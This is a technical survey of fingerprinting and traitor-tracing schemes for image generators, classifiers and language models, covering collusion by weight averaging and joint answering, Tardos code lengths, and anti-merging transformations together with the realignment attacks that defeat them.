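Fei and colleagues measured how averaging affects tracing. Their own scheme includes a defence that ruins the pictures of an averaged model, but they also tested it without the defence, along with four earlier schemes. All five use random strings, and for each scheme they averaged 20 random pairs of copies. The detection rate in the table is the share of the averaged model's pictures that the distributor can attribute to a given colluder when the threshold allows one false match in 10,000.

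| Scheme | Bit accuracy for a colluder | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized normalization | 76.3% | 0.53 |
| Stable Signature | 75.2% | 0.41 |
| WOUAF | 76.0% | 0.47 |
| AquaLoRA | 71.0% | 0.45 |
| Fei and colleagues, no defence | 74.7% | 0.47 |

The colluders lose little image quality by averaging. Fei and colleagues measured quality with the FID score, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures and is lower for better generators. The unmarked model scored 23.26, and the averaged models scored between 23.55 and 24.19 for every scheme except AquaLoRA, whose score rose from 24.92 for a single copy to 27.79 for the average.

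Two colluders' random strings agree on half of their bits on average, and the averaged model keeps those bits. Where the strings differ, each bit read from the averaged model is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so it matches a given colluder's bit half the time. Each colluder's expected bit accuracy is therefore 75 percent, or 36 of 48 bits.

The detection rates follow from the same numbers. An innocent user matches 24 bits on average and reaches the detection threshold of 37 about once in 10,000 times. That threshold is just above a colluder's average score. If every bit behaves as described, a colluder reaches it in 44 percent of cases, in the middle of the range that Fei and colleagues measured.

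No other threshold solves the problem. In the rest of their tests, Fei and colleagues required 41 matches, which identified single copies perfectly, but a member of a two-person coalition would reach 41 only about 6 percent of the time. Accusing whoever matches best is also unreliable, because the better-matching colluder typically has about 38 matches, and with 10,000 users, the chance that some innocent user has at least as many is about one in four.

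### A majority vote among the weights

For more than two colluders, suppose that the reader returns whichever bit most of the copies have and flips a coin if there is a tie. This is the majority strategy from the theory of fingerprinting codes. When the number of colluders is odd, the other members sometimes split evenly, and then a colluder's own bit decides the vote. Otherwise that colluder is as likely to be on the losing side as on the winning one. With random strings and k colluders, each one's expected bit accuracy is

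$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{2^k}\binom{k-1}{\lfloor k/2\rfloor},$$

a formula that also covers even numbers. The table sets it beside the measurements, and beside interleaving, in which each bit comes from a random member.

| Colluders | Majority vote | Interleaving | Personalized normalization | Stable Signature | WOUAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 75.7% | 71.5% | 73.6% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 69.2% |
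| 10 | 62.3% | 55.0% | 63.5% | 62.1% | 60.8% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 52.5% | 57.1% | 56.0% | 57.6% |

The majority vote predicts the measurements well, unlike interleaving. All the measured figures correspond to a whole number of matching bits in a single coalition, so Fei and colleagues probably tested one coalition of each size. If so, chance alone would shift a figure by one or two percentage points. With 20 colluders, all three schemes fall slightly below the prediction, perhaps because a vote of eleven to nine leaves a mark too weak to read reliably. Picture quality barely changed with the number of colluders.

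So averaging largely satisfies the marking assumption in these schemes. It is also one of the colluders' weaker strategies. With ten colluders among a million users, the distributor needs a code more than six times as long to resist interleaving as to resist a majority vote. Colluders might be able to combine weights in a way that comes closer to interleaving, but these tests don't show how well that would work.

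Averaging the models unequally only shifts the risk of being traced from one colluder to another, as it does with pictures. When Fei and colleagues gave one copy less weight in the average and the other more, the first colluder's bit accuracy fell and the second's rose.

### Why 48 bits are too few

If the marks obey the marking assumption, the distributor could replace the random strings with a fingerprinting code. That is difficult with 48 bits, given the code lengths worked out earlier, which all allow a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation.

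| Users | Colluders | Code | Positions | Compared with 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | Fair coins, best match accused | 136 | 3 times |
| 1,000 | 10 | Tardos, symmetric score | 6,818 | 142 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Tardos, symmetric score | 10,226 | 213 times |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | Shortest possible for large coalitions | 4,145 | 86 times |

The capacities Amiri calculated for small coalitions lead to the same conclusion. Against two colluders, 48 positions provide at most 12 bits, enough to distinguish about 4,000 users. Against three colluders they can distinguish about 26 users, and against four, about six. These numbers are optimistic because they include no margin for false accusations.

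Fei and colleagues also name limited capacity as an obstacle to tracing codes. Elsewhere they calculate that 48 bits could serve up to about 20 million users even if any two fingerprints had to differ in at least 12 positions. But that spacing is meant for misread bits and lets the distributor correct only five errors, while averaging two copies produces about twelve mismatches with each colluder's string.

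Longer strings are possible but are read less accurately. Feng and colleagues extended AquaLoRA to 64 bits and to 100 bits, and read 94.5 percent and 90.1 percent of the bits correctly. For a Tardos code, random errors at these rates reduce the useful length of the 64-bit string to about 51 positions and that of the 100-bit string to about 64. The 100-bit version is still better, but its 36 extra bits add only 13 useful positions.

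Generating more pictures doesn't add positions to the code either, because every picture from a copy carries the same string. The extra pictures can reduce reading errors. The distributor could add up scores over several releases of a model, as with a series of films. Three releases with 48 fresh bits each would be enough for the first row of the table, if the same two licensees colluded every time.

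More pictures could help in another way. Suppose that a disputed bit changes from picture to picture while an agreed bit stays the same. The distributor could then tell which positions are disputed, and a suspected pair would have to fit at all 48. Two innocent users with random strings fit at any one position with probability 3/8, so they fit everywhere with probability

$$\left(\frac38\right)^{48} \approx 4\times10^{-21}.$$

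A million users form only about 500 billion pairs, so a wrong pair would almost never fit. The 48 bits would therefore identify both colluders, even though they are too few for a fingerprinting code. However, this method depends on the colluders averaging their models, and the averages in Feng and colleagues' table do not show whether disputed bits change between pictures.

### Answers that belong to no colluder

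A classifier returns only a label, which has no room for the faint pattern a picture can carry. The distributor instead marks a classifier's answers using triggers, which are secret inputs with two permitted answers, one for a 0 and one for a 1. The distributor trains each copy to give the answer that matches the user's bit. These marks are less likely to survive averaging, because a network has to memorise an answer that conflicts with everything else it has learned, and two copies may memorise it in different ways.

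A toy network shows what can go wrong. The trigger is a picture of a ship, and the permitted answers are "cat" for a 0 and "dog" for a 1. The unmarked network gives "ship" 3 points and the other labels none. In Alice's copy, a hidden neuron responds to the trigger with strength 2 and connects to "cat" with weight 2, adding 4 points. Carol's copy encodes the same bit with a different neuron. Bob's copy uses a third neuron to add 4 points to "dog".

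| Copy | Cat | Dog | Ship | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 4 | 0 | 3 | Cat |
| Bob | 0 | 4 | 3 | Dog |
| Carol | 4 | 0 | 3 | Cat |
| Average of Alice and Bob | 1 | 1 | 3 | Ship |
| Average of Alice and Carol | 2 | 0 | 3 | Ship |

Averaging halves both the neuron's response and the weight that passes it on, so each memorised answer keeps only a quarter of its points. The average of Alice's and Bob's copies gives an answer that neither copy gave. This does little harm, because the two copies differ at that position and the distributor can count the answer as a blank. Averaging Alice's and Carol's copies is more serious, because both copies answer "cat" but the average answers "ship", which breaks the marking assumption.

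When k colluders who all have the same bit average their weights, the memorised answer keeps all of its points if their copies store the bit in the same neuron, but only 1/k of them if each copy uses a different neuron. The result therefore depends on how the distributor makes the copies. AquaLoRA builds every copy from the same A, B and $v_i$, so a given bit always changes the weights in the same way. If the distributor trains each copy separately, the same bit may change the weights differently in each one.

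In the toy network, the lost marks are ones on which the colluders agree, and under arcsine biases a coalition's average score comes entirely from such marks. If the losses were random, a somewhat longer Tardos code could make up for them, provided the distributor recognised the forbidden answers and left those positions out.

Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González combined triggers with Tardos codes in *Towards traitor tracing in black-and-white-box DNN watermarking with Tardos-based codes* (2023). The two fit together because each trigger can serve as a position in the code. The secret bias determines how many users get each answer, and the distributor scores users on the suspect model's answers. Liu and colleagues, whose scheme for language models comes next, count this work among approaches that often require compute-intensive retraining for every copy.

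BlackCATT, from February 2026, accounts for collusion during training. Such training has to ensure that both individual copies and averages of copies give permitted answers to the triggers. In the toy network, it would have to push Alice's and Carol's copies towards the same neuron.

### Coalitions against a language model

PPMoE, a scheme by Liu and colleagues, marks mixture-of-experts language models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. PPMoE uses the router's selection as the mark. If a prompt begins with the secret trigger for a position in the licensee's codeword, the router in a certain layer selects an expert that stands for the symbol at that position.

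The distributor trains one low-rank correction, called an adapter, for every possible symbol at every position. With 16 positions and four symbols, there are 64 adapters. A licensee's copy is the base model plus the 16 adapters that match the symbols in that licensee's codeword. Training all 64 adapters took 1.3 hours on one graphics processor for the smallest model, and assembling another copy took 0.6 seconds.

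The adapters have to work in combinations, so Liu and colleagues regularly trained them with a random codeword's worth of adapters switched on together. When they left this out, they could read the complete codeword from only 25 of 50 copies, compared with all 50 otherwise. (These copies each belonged to one licensee. The training prepares the adapters for being added together, and does not simulate collusion.)

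All licensees with the same symbol at a position have the same adapter there, so if the colluders' symbols match, averaging their weights leaves that adapter at full strength. If their symbols differ, each adapter's strength falls to the share of colluders who have it. A distributor with the pirate's weights can subtract the base model's weights and work out how much of each adapter is left. For a single unaltered copy, this gave strengths above 0.9998 for the adapters that were present and 0.0001 for the others.

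Suppose five colluders average their models, and the result has strengths of 0.4, 0.6, 0 and 0 for the four symbols at one position. Two of them have the first symbol and three have the second, so every licensee with the third or fourth is innocent. The distributor looks for coalitions that match the counts at every position. If several coalitions fit, the distributor can safely accuse only someone who belongs to all of them, much as in a code with the identifiable parent property.

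Liu and colleagues averaged the weights of 2 to 100 copies. The table gives the sizes of the largest coalitions they could trace in every trial, first for naming all the colluders and then for naming at least one.

| Codeword | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 positions, 4 symbols | 5 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 |
| 16 positions, 4 symbols | 20 / 30 | 8 / 8 | 5 / 5 |
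| 32 positions, 4 symbols | 64 / 100 | 16 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 8 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 20 / 20 | 8 / 8 |
| 12 positions, 16 symbols | 64 / 100 | 50 / 64 | 20 / 20 |

The most impressive entries are weak evidence, because a coalition of 100 among 100 licensees includes everybody and no accusation can be wrong. The last column is more informative, and its 20 colluders among 10,000 licensees are still far more than the picture schemes can handle. All five language models gave identical results, which suggests that the code sets these limits, as it did in DeepMarks.

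Liu and colleagues also derive a necessary condition for naming every colluder. The number of possible coalitions must not exceed the number of possible readings. For c colluders among n licensees, with k positions and q symbols, this gives

$$\binom{n}{c} \le \binom{c+q-1}{q-1}^{k}.$$

With two colluders, four symbols and eight positions, there are $10^8$ possible readings and about $5\times10^7$ pairs among 10,000 licensees. The condition holds, but tracing still failed (first row of the table) because some readings are much more common than others, and many pairs share the same one.

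### From exact fractions to a full Tardos code

PPMoE takes its codewords from the Tardos family. For each position, the distributor draws secret symbol probabilities from a distribution that, with two symbols, is the arcsine distribution. But Liu and colleagues trace coalitions by matching the fractions of symbols, and they do not describe a Tardos score with a threshold. Their codewords are also far too short for one. For 10,000 users, five colluders and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false accusation, the binary formula for large coalitions gives a length of about 2,000 symbols, while PPMoE's codewords have only 16.

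The difference arises because a Tardos code works whatever the colluders write where their copies differ, while PPMoE's matching relies on them to average their copies. Averaging leaves a record of how many members have each symbol. Colluders who averaged their copies unequally would no longer leave simple fractions like two fifths, and those who took different layers from different copies would leave different mixtures in different layers. The collusion tests cover neither attack, and they assume that the distributor has the model's weights. Liu and colleagues recovered 234 of 240 codewords of individual licensees from generated text alone, but they did not try this with coalitions.

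Colluders might also recover the base model, which PPMoE's distributor keeps secret. Their copies differ from it only by low-rank corrections, and Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen recovered base models from such copies. Adapters that all the colluders share would probably survive, because the colluders cannot separate them from the base by comparing copies. With four symbols, two colluders share about half of their adapters and eight share about 9 percent. In a 16-position codeword, eight colluders would leave about one position intact, which is too little to trace anyone.

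PPMoE could not simply extend its codewords to Tardos length. Every symbol at every position needs its own expert, and the distributor avoids the most frequently used experts so that ordinary prompts do not trigger the marks. With two symbols and three marked layers, the largest tested model would have room for 168 positions. Marking more layers would add positions, but Liu and colleagues marked only middle layers because marks in early layers respond poorly to triggers and marks in late layers harm the output.

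The weights have room for a much longer code. The smallest of the five models has 6.9 billion parameters, so a Tardos code of 6,818 positions, enough for a thousand licensees and ten colluders, would leave about a million weights for each position. Reading marks linearly from the weights, as in DeepMarks, does not use up experts or require triggers. PPMoE does not test such a code, which would need codewords hundreds of times longer than PPMoE's and a score that works whatever the colluders do with their copies.

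## Coalitions that answer from several language models at once

Colluders can attack without merging their copies. If Alice, Bob and Dave run three companies that license the same language model, they can send every customer's question to all three copies and then choose which answer to pass on. The attack changes no weights, so it works even on copies that cannot be averaged.

### Three ways to combine the answers

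When the distributor sends a trigger to a suspect service, a copy trained on that trigger gives the trained answer, and any other copy gives the ordinary one. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways for a coalition to hide the trained answers. The coalition can return the most common answer among its copies, or reply only when they all agree. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) also considers returning the least common answer. The table shows what a customer or a distributor receives from three colluders.

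| Colluders who hold the trigger | Majority | Minority | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | trained | trained | trained |
| 2 | trained | ordinary | no reply |
| 1 | ordinary | trained | no reply |
| 0 | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary |

The distributor has to put the same trigger in several copies. If each copy has its own triggers, at most one colluder holds any given trigger. A coalition of three can then hide the trained answer by returning the majority answer or by refusing to answer when the copies disagree. Returning the least common answer would expose the colluders, but they don't have to use that method.

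### Sharing triggers at random

Nasery and colleagues do this by chance:

1. The distributor prepares ℓ triggers, each with a trained answer.
2. Each copy receives each trigger with probability p, independently of all the other copies.
3. To trace a suspect service, the distributor sends it all ℓ triggers.
4. Whenever a trained answer comes back, every copy that holds that trigger gains a point.
5. The distributor accuses the licensee whose copy has the highest score.

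The distributor can release copies one at a time, as with a Tardos code. If a licensee acts alone, their copy scores about ℓp points and any other copy scores about ℓp².

To work against coalitions, the scheme needs what Nasery and colleagues call the unanimous-response assumption, which is that if all the colluders' copies give the same answer, the coalition returns that answer. This is another form of the marking assumption, where a copy has a 1 for each trigger it holds and a 0 for each one it doesn't.

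The assumption is plausible because nearly all the questions on which the copies agree come from real customers, who want the model's best answer. But it is not guaranteed. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that even a single host can evade this scheme's checks while keeping the model useful.

### Three colluders among 2,048 copies

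Nasery and colleagues tested the scheme for 2,048 copies and coalitions of three, with p = 0.243. They detected a colluder almost every time when they used more than 2,048 triggers, with about 500 in each copy. Besides the three attacks in the table, they tried a stronger one from their proof, in which the colluders also give the trained answer to some triggers that only one of them holds.

The expected scores below explain the result. They are for 2,048 triggers and assume that copies without a trigger all give the same ordinary answer. The last column gives the colluders' lead in standard deviations of an innocent copy's score.

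| Attack | Trained answers returned | Colluder's score | Innocent copy's score | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 29 | 29 | 7 | 9.6 |
| Majority | 304 | 212 | 74 | 18.5 |
| Minority | 885 | 315 | 215 | 7.8 |
| Strongest attack | 217 | 92 | 53 | 6.2 |

The highest-scoring of about 2,000 innocent copies should be about 3.5 standard deviations above average, so the colluders still score well above it even under the strongest attack.

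A model can hold far more than 500 triggers. Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 into Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Earlier methods that also used natural English sentences as triggers damaged the model after about 256 triggers. Those methods trained the model to give random answers, which takes large changes to the weights. Nasery and colleagues instead chose unusual but sensible answers. They ranked the next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones, which together held 80 percent of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. One trigger is a sentence about majestic mountains and serene oceans, which the marked model continues with "and everything in between".

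The spare capacity is useful because a host may filter out a trigger after seeing it. If each trigger works only once, 24,576 triggers are enough for about 49 tests of the size above.

Fine-tuning also removes triggers. In one test, it removed 23 percent of 1,024 triggers. If three colluders each fine-tuned their own copy and lost different triggers at that rate, fewer than half of their shared triggers would remain in all three. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of fine-tuning and collusion to future work.

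### How many triggers the proof requires

Nasery and colleagues also prove that the scheme works against any coalition of up to c members that obeys the assumption, no matter how it answers when its copies disagree. If all c colluders hold the same F triggers, they have to give the trained answer to each one, so every colluder gains F points.

The colluders may also give the trained answer to E further triggers. This raises their own scores, but it also gives points to innocent copies and increases the role of luck. The best triggers are ones that only one colluder holds, spread evenly over the coalition, because each colluder's score then rises only to F + E/c.

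An innocent copy holds each of these F + E triggers with probability p. To draw level with the colluders, it must exceed its expected score by

$$F(1-p) + E\left(\frac1c - p\right).$$

The distributor has to keep p below 1/c. Otherwise the second term is zero or negative, and the colluders can hide among the innocent by answering more triggers. The proof uses p = 1/(2c). The colluders' best choice is then E = (c − 2)F for two or more colluders, and a standard bound on luck puts the chance that a given innocent copy catches up at no more than

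$$e^{-F/(2c)}.$$

For n copies, the total chance of such an error stays below ε/2 if F is at least 2c ln(2n/ε). The other ε/2 covers the chance that the colluders share fewer triggers than expected. The proof keeps that chance small enough by setting the expected value of F to twice the minimum.

All c colluders hold a given trigger with probability $p^c = 1/(2c)^c$, so the expected value of F is $\ell/(2c)^c$. Setting this equal to 4c ln(2n/ε) gives

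$$\ell = 4c\,(2c)^c \ln\frac{2n}{\varepsilon} = O\!\left(2^c c^{\,c+1}\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The size of the coalition matters far more than the number of copies, which has little effect because it appears only inside the logarithm. The table uses 2,048 copies and ε = 0.001. Its last column gives the length of a Tardos code with Laarhoven and de Weger's proven constant of 23.79.

| Colluders | $2^c c^{c+1}$ | Triggers in total | Triggers in each copy | Tardos code |
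|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 1,949 | 487 | 1,383 |
| 3 | 648 | 39,465 | 6,577 | 3,112 |
| 5 | 500,000 | 30 million | 3 million | 8,643 |

Going from three colluders to five multiplies the number of triggers by about 770 but makes the Tardos code less than three times as long.

The proof's bound is loose, since 2,048 triggers were nearly enough in the experiment with three colluders. But the number of triggers needed does grow steeply with the size of the coalition. If the distributor picks the best p for each coalition size and wants the same lead of 6.2 standard deviations over innocent copies, a normal approximation gives about 25,000 triggers for four colluders and 385,000 for five. Each copy would have to hold about 4,800 of them for four colluders or 62,000 for five, and 62,000 is two and a half times as many as Nasery and colleagues put into Llama.

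### Why a Tardos code is shorter

The colluders must give the trained answer to any trigger they all hold, but such triggers are rare when the distributor uses a single value of p. With p = 1/10, five colluders have only one trigger in 100,000 in common. The distributor can't make shared triggers common by raising p, because p has to stay below 1/c.

With the arcsine biases of a Tardos code, five colluders all have a 1 at about a quarter of the positions, but at many of these positions 1s are common among all copies and so earn few points. The symmetric score also counts the positions where all the colluders have a 0, whereas Nasery and colleagues give points only for trained answers.

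Giving each trigger its own probability and scoring the answers as Tardos codes do should therefore shorten the scheme, though this is inferred from the theory and has not been tested on language models. The closest experiment is in *BlackCATT* (Rodríguez-Lois, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which used varied biases for triggers in image classifiers and traced models made by averaging the weights of several copies. With 250 triggers and 20 participants, the method caught at least one member of every five-person coalition tested on one classifier, but missed 54 percent of such coalitions on another. A Tardos code might do better against joint answering, because running the copies side by side preserves their trained answers, while averaging can destroy them.

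The total length would be shorter, but each copy would have to hold about half of all the triggers instead of a small share.

| Colluders | In each copy, single p (estimate) | In each copy, Tardos code (proven length) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 1,556 |
| 4 | 4,800 | 2,766 |
| 5 | 62,000 | 4,322 |
| 10 | – | 17,286 |

For three colluders, the simpler scheme probably needs fewer triggers per copy than the Tardos code, but for four or more the Tardos code needs fewer. Even the Tardos code for ten colluders would fit within the 24,576 triggers that Llama held.

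### Whether the cost of running several models keeps coalitions small

Nasery and colleagues doubt that the steep growth will matter in practice. A coalition of c hosts has to run c models for every question, which costs c times as much as running one, so they expect only small coalitions to be profitable.

Some coalitions can answer with less computation than that. Cheng and colleagues find that a majority vote can require running as few as half the copies, rounded up, because the rest cannot change the result once that many agree. Five colluders can therefore vote by running as few as three models. However, majority voting is the easiest attack to trace. Against 2,048 triggers with p = 0.243, a code for three colluders, five voters would score about 124 points each and an innocent copy about 48.

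Refusal is far more dangerous, though it costs five times as much with five colluders. On average, the five would have fewer than two of the 2,048 triggers in common. If they shared exactly two, about 120 innocent copies would also contain both and tie with the colluders for the highest score. The tracing rule has no minimum score, so the distributor would probably accuse an innocent licensee. With a Tardos code, the distributor would more likely accuse nobody, because the code's threshold limits false accusations however many users collude.

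The argument from cost is therefore reasonable for the attacks that matter, but only if the cost keeps coalitions to three or four members. Whether a fivefold computing bill is enough depends on what the hosts gain. A company with few customers and a large licence fee to avoid might pay it. Colluders who average their weights avoid this cost because they end up with a single model.

### Planning which copies share a trigger

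The distributor can also plan which copies share a trigger instead of choosing them at random. Cheng and colleagues proposed a scheme for coalitions that refuse or vote by majority. To find up to c colluders who refuse, the distributor divides the suspects into c + 1 groups and, for each group, puts one trigger in every copy outside it. At most c groups contain colluders, so at least one group has none, and all the colluders hold the trigger left out of that group. When the coalition returns the answer trained for that trigger, the distributor clears the group and repeats the process with the remaining suspects.

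If the distributor could add triggers during the search, three colluders among 2,048 copies would take about 132 questions. In reality all the triggers must be in place before release, so Cheng and colleagues use many random divisions, and the number of triggers grows as

$$(c^2\log n + c^4\log c)\,\log\frac1\varepsilon.$$

This grows far more slowly than $2^c c^{c+1}$ and identifies the whole coalition, but only if the colluders follow one of the two expected rules. Suppose two colluders, Alice and Bob, are in different groups. The trigger that skips Alice's group is in Bob's copy but not in hers. If they return the trigger's trained answer, the distributor wrongly clears Alice.

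Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, plan the overlaps for pairs. Their method, Chain & Hash, uses a cryptographic hash function to determine the trained answer to each secret question, so that nobody can later invent questions to fit a model's existing answers. Two correct answers out of ten are enough to claim a model. To resist collusion, every pair of copies must share at least two questions. With n copies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the distributor needs at least

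$$n(n-1)$$

questions if each question serves only one pair. That is 9,900 questions for 100 copies, with 198 in each copy. For 2,048 copies it is about 4.2 million, with 4,094 in each.

If Alice and Bob refuse to answer whenever their copies disagree, they still return the trained answers to the two questions they share, which identifies them. If Dave joins, he shares two questions with Alice and two with Bob, but the rule does not require all three to share a question. When only two of them hold a question, the third copy disagrees and the coalition refuses, so the distributor may receive no trained answers. Majority voting would still expose them, because each pair outvotes the third member on the questions that pair shares.

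Russinovich and colleagues state that any group of colluders should have questions in common, but they calculate the number of questions needed only for pairs. If the rule were extended to every group of three, again with two separate questions per group, 100 copies would need 323,400 questions in total, with 9,702 in each copy.

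## Transformations that make merged models fail

Tracing attempts to identify colluders after they have built a working model. A distributor of AI models can also try to stop them earlier, by preparing the copies so that each works alone but an average of several does not. This is possible because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. It is not possible with films, because the average of two nearly identical pictures is always a good picture.

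### Three changes that leave the output alone

The example network has one input and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its incoming weight and then by its outgoing weight, and the network adds the two results. With the weights in the first row of the table, the network multiplies any input by 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 8.

| Copy | Neuron 1: in, out | Neuron 2: in, out | Output for an input of 1 |
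|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3, 2 | −1, −2 | 8 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, −2 | 3, 2 | 8 |
| Neuron 1 rescaled | 30, 0.2 | −1, −2 | 8 |
| Neuron 1 with signs flipped | −3, −2 | −1, −2 | 8 |
| Average of original and swapped | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Average of original and rescaled | 16.5, 1.1 | −1, −2 | 20.15 |
| Average of original and flipped | 0, 0 | −1, −2 | 2 |

Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the sum. Rescaling multiplies one weight by ten and divides the other by ten, so the changes cancel, as do two flipped signs. All four copies therefore give the same answer, but averaging them combines weights that no longer correspond, so the merged model gives the wrong answer.

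Many networks also replace negative numbers with zero between layers. In these networks, swapping and rescaling by a positive factor still work, but flipping signs does not, because neuron 1 would pass on 0 instead of 3.

### A decoder that breaks when averaged

Fei and colleagues use all three changes to protect their marked image generator. They insert a small module just before the last layer of the decoder, where the picture consists of 128 channels, each a grid of numbers. For the 128 values x at one point of the grid, the module computes

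$$W_2(\gamma \odot W_1x + \beta),$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are tables of weights that mix the channels, and ⊙ multiplies each channel by its own number. The user's 48-bit fingerprint determines γ and β. Everything else is the same for all users until the distributor applies the anti-collusion transformation, which has three parts:

1. Permutation shuffles the channels between the two layers, moving the rows of $W_1$, the entries of γ and β, and the columns of $W_2$ in the same way.
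2. Scaling multiplies a channel's row of $W_1$ by a number a and its column of $W_2$ by a number b. To compensate, it divides the channel's entry in γ by ab and its entry in β by b.
3. Sign flipping does the same with values of a and b that are 1 or −1.

Each user gets a different random transformation. A single copy still produces the same pictures, and making another copy requires no training.

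When two colluders average their copies, the FID score (lower is better) rises from about 24 for a single copy to 79.5. Without the transformation, the average scores 23.55. Adding more colluders does not restore the quality. Fei and colleagues also measured, in decibels, how closely the pictures match those of the unmarked model. A single copy scored about 32 and averages of three to twenty copies scored between 11 and 13, while the three earlier schemes they tested stayed near 30. The pictures were badly damaged even when the average gave one of two copies only a tenth of the weight.

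Fei and colleagues tried three other ways of merging two copies: taking each weight from a randomly chosen copy, taking whichever weight is larger in absolute value, and taking the root mean square of the two. All three scored between 5 and 6.3 decibels. These results add only limited support, because the three rules also combine weights position by position and so fail for the same reason as averaging. Their version of the root mean square also turns negative weights positive, which would damage an unprotected model too. Fei and colleagues report no test of the three rules without the transformation.

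Colluders cannot simply delete the module either. That did reduce the fingerprint to guesswork, but it raised the FID score to 185.

### An earlier generator with the same effect

Fei and colleagues describe their work as the first to address collusion against fingerprinted image generators. That claim is too broad. In *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (February 2025), Lei, Gai and colleagues had already considered users who average their models' weights, and reported that averaging significantly reduces image quality.

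A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Their scheme, DistriMark, hides the user's mark in the starting noise. Anyone who holds the model could start from other noise, so Lei and colleagues also feed the starting noise into the decoder and train the decoder to produce a good picture only if the noise carries a mark. In one configuration, pictures from marked noise scored 30.8 decibels and pictures from ordinary noise scored 14.7. They say averaged models fail because the decoder receives different signals from different users, but they give no figures for the failure. They concede that one user could retrain another's decoder to accept their own noise, which might let one user pass for another.

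Fei and colleagues' narrower claim is that they use transformations that provably leave each copy's function unchanged, and that they measure the damage for coalitions of up to twenty. But Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025) had already shuffled and rescaled weights to stop merging. Their March 2025 paper, *Disrupting Model Merging*, tested this on Stable Diffusion, among other models. They wanted to stop people from merging a published model with models trained for other purposes, and their copies carried no fingerprints.

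### Realigning the copies

The obvious reply for colluders is to undo the shuffling before they average. Fei and colleagues discuss this only in theory, and Lei and colleagues do not try it (their copies have no secret shuffle to undo). Fei and colleagues assume that the colluders know how the transformation works but not the random seeds behind it. With C channels, they count

$$C!\cdot 2^{2C}$$

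combinations of shuffles and signs, or about $4\times10^{292}$ for 128 channels, and conclude that nobody can find the right one by guessing.

But colluders can match the channels one at a time. Before the transformation, $W_1$ is the same in every copy, so each row in Alice's copy is a multiple of exactly one row in Bob's. Suppose one of her rows begins 3, 1, −2 and one of his begins −6, −2, 4. If the remaining entries also differ by a factor of −2, the two rows belong to the same channel, and that factor gives their relative scaling and sign. Comparing each of her rows with each of his takes 128 × 128 = 16,384 comparisons. The columns of $W_2$ give the other factor in the same way, and the two factors determine how to correct γ and β. This attack follows from the published formulas, but nobody has reported trying it on this generator.

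Researchers have long matched neurons in harder cases, where no two rows agree exactly. *Git Re-Basin* (2022) aligns separately trained networks by pairing their neurons so that the weights overlap most. For a single layer this is an assignment problem, like giving each of 128 workers one of 128 jobs, and *Model Merging* notes that standard algorithms solve it in polynomial time. Finding the best pairing for all layers together is NP-hard, according to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), which means no known efficient method always succeeds. The usual procedure therefore holds all layers but one fixed, solves for that one, and repeats across the layers until nothing changes. The result may not be the best possible, but it can be good enough for averaging. Fei's transformation affects only one module, so it avoids the difficulty of matching many layers together.

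Realignment has also defeated similar defences in experiments. Wei and colleagues tested it on their own method. In *Model Unmerging*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) considered shuffles too easy to reverse, so they modified the attention layers instead, which relate different parts of the input to one another. These layers multiply certain pairs of weight tables, so a distributor can multiply one table by a secret matrix and the other by its inverse without changing the product. They reported that realignment recovered only about 5 percent of the original performance.

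Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, reached the opposite result with a better attack. Fine-tuning had changed the weights by only a hundredth to a thousandth of their overall size. The protected weights $W^p$ are therefore almost the public base model's weights $W_{pre}$ multiplied by the secret matrix. The attacker looks for the matrix T that minimises

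$$\|W^pT - W_{pre}\|^2,$$

a least-squares problem with an exact formula for the answer, and multiplies the protected weights by T. For shuffled neurons, the attack solves an assignment problem instead. The table gives the accuracy of merged image classifiers on the protected model's task. The first two rows come from Wei and colleagues and the rest from Guo and colleagues, who used other tasks.

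| Defence | No defence | With defence | After realignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling and rescaling | 84.1% | 7.1% | 80.3% |
| The same, with a tenth of the weights deleted | 84.1% | 7.0% | 64.4% |
| Shuffling and rescaling | 67.2% | 5.5% | 66.4% |
| Secret matrices in attention layers | 67.2% | 5.1% | 66.4% |
| Secret matrices after special training | 67.2% | 4.6% | 27.4% |

The attack worked just as well on a language model with 7 billion parameters, raising the average score from 2.3 to 49.0. An unprotected merger scored 49.1.

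The models merged in these experiments were trained for different tasks. Individualized copies are more alike, so they should be easier to realign. Colluders also do not need the public base model if they can use one of their own copies as the reference.

The special training in the last row, a countermeasure by Guo and colleagues, pushes the attention weights away from the base model during fine-tuning, so that the base model is of little use for estimating the secret matrix. The model's accuracy fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent. But if a distributor trains one model this way and then makes all the copies from it, the copies will still be close to one another. The distributor would have to train each copy separately, pushing its weights in a different direction.

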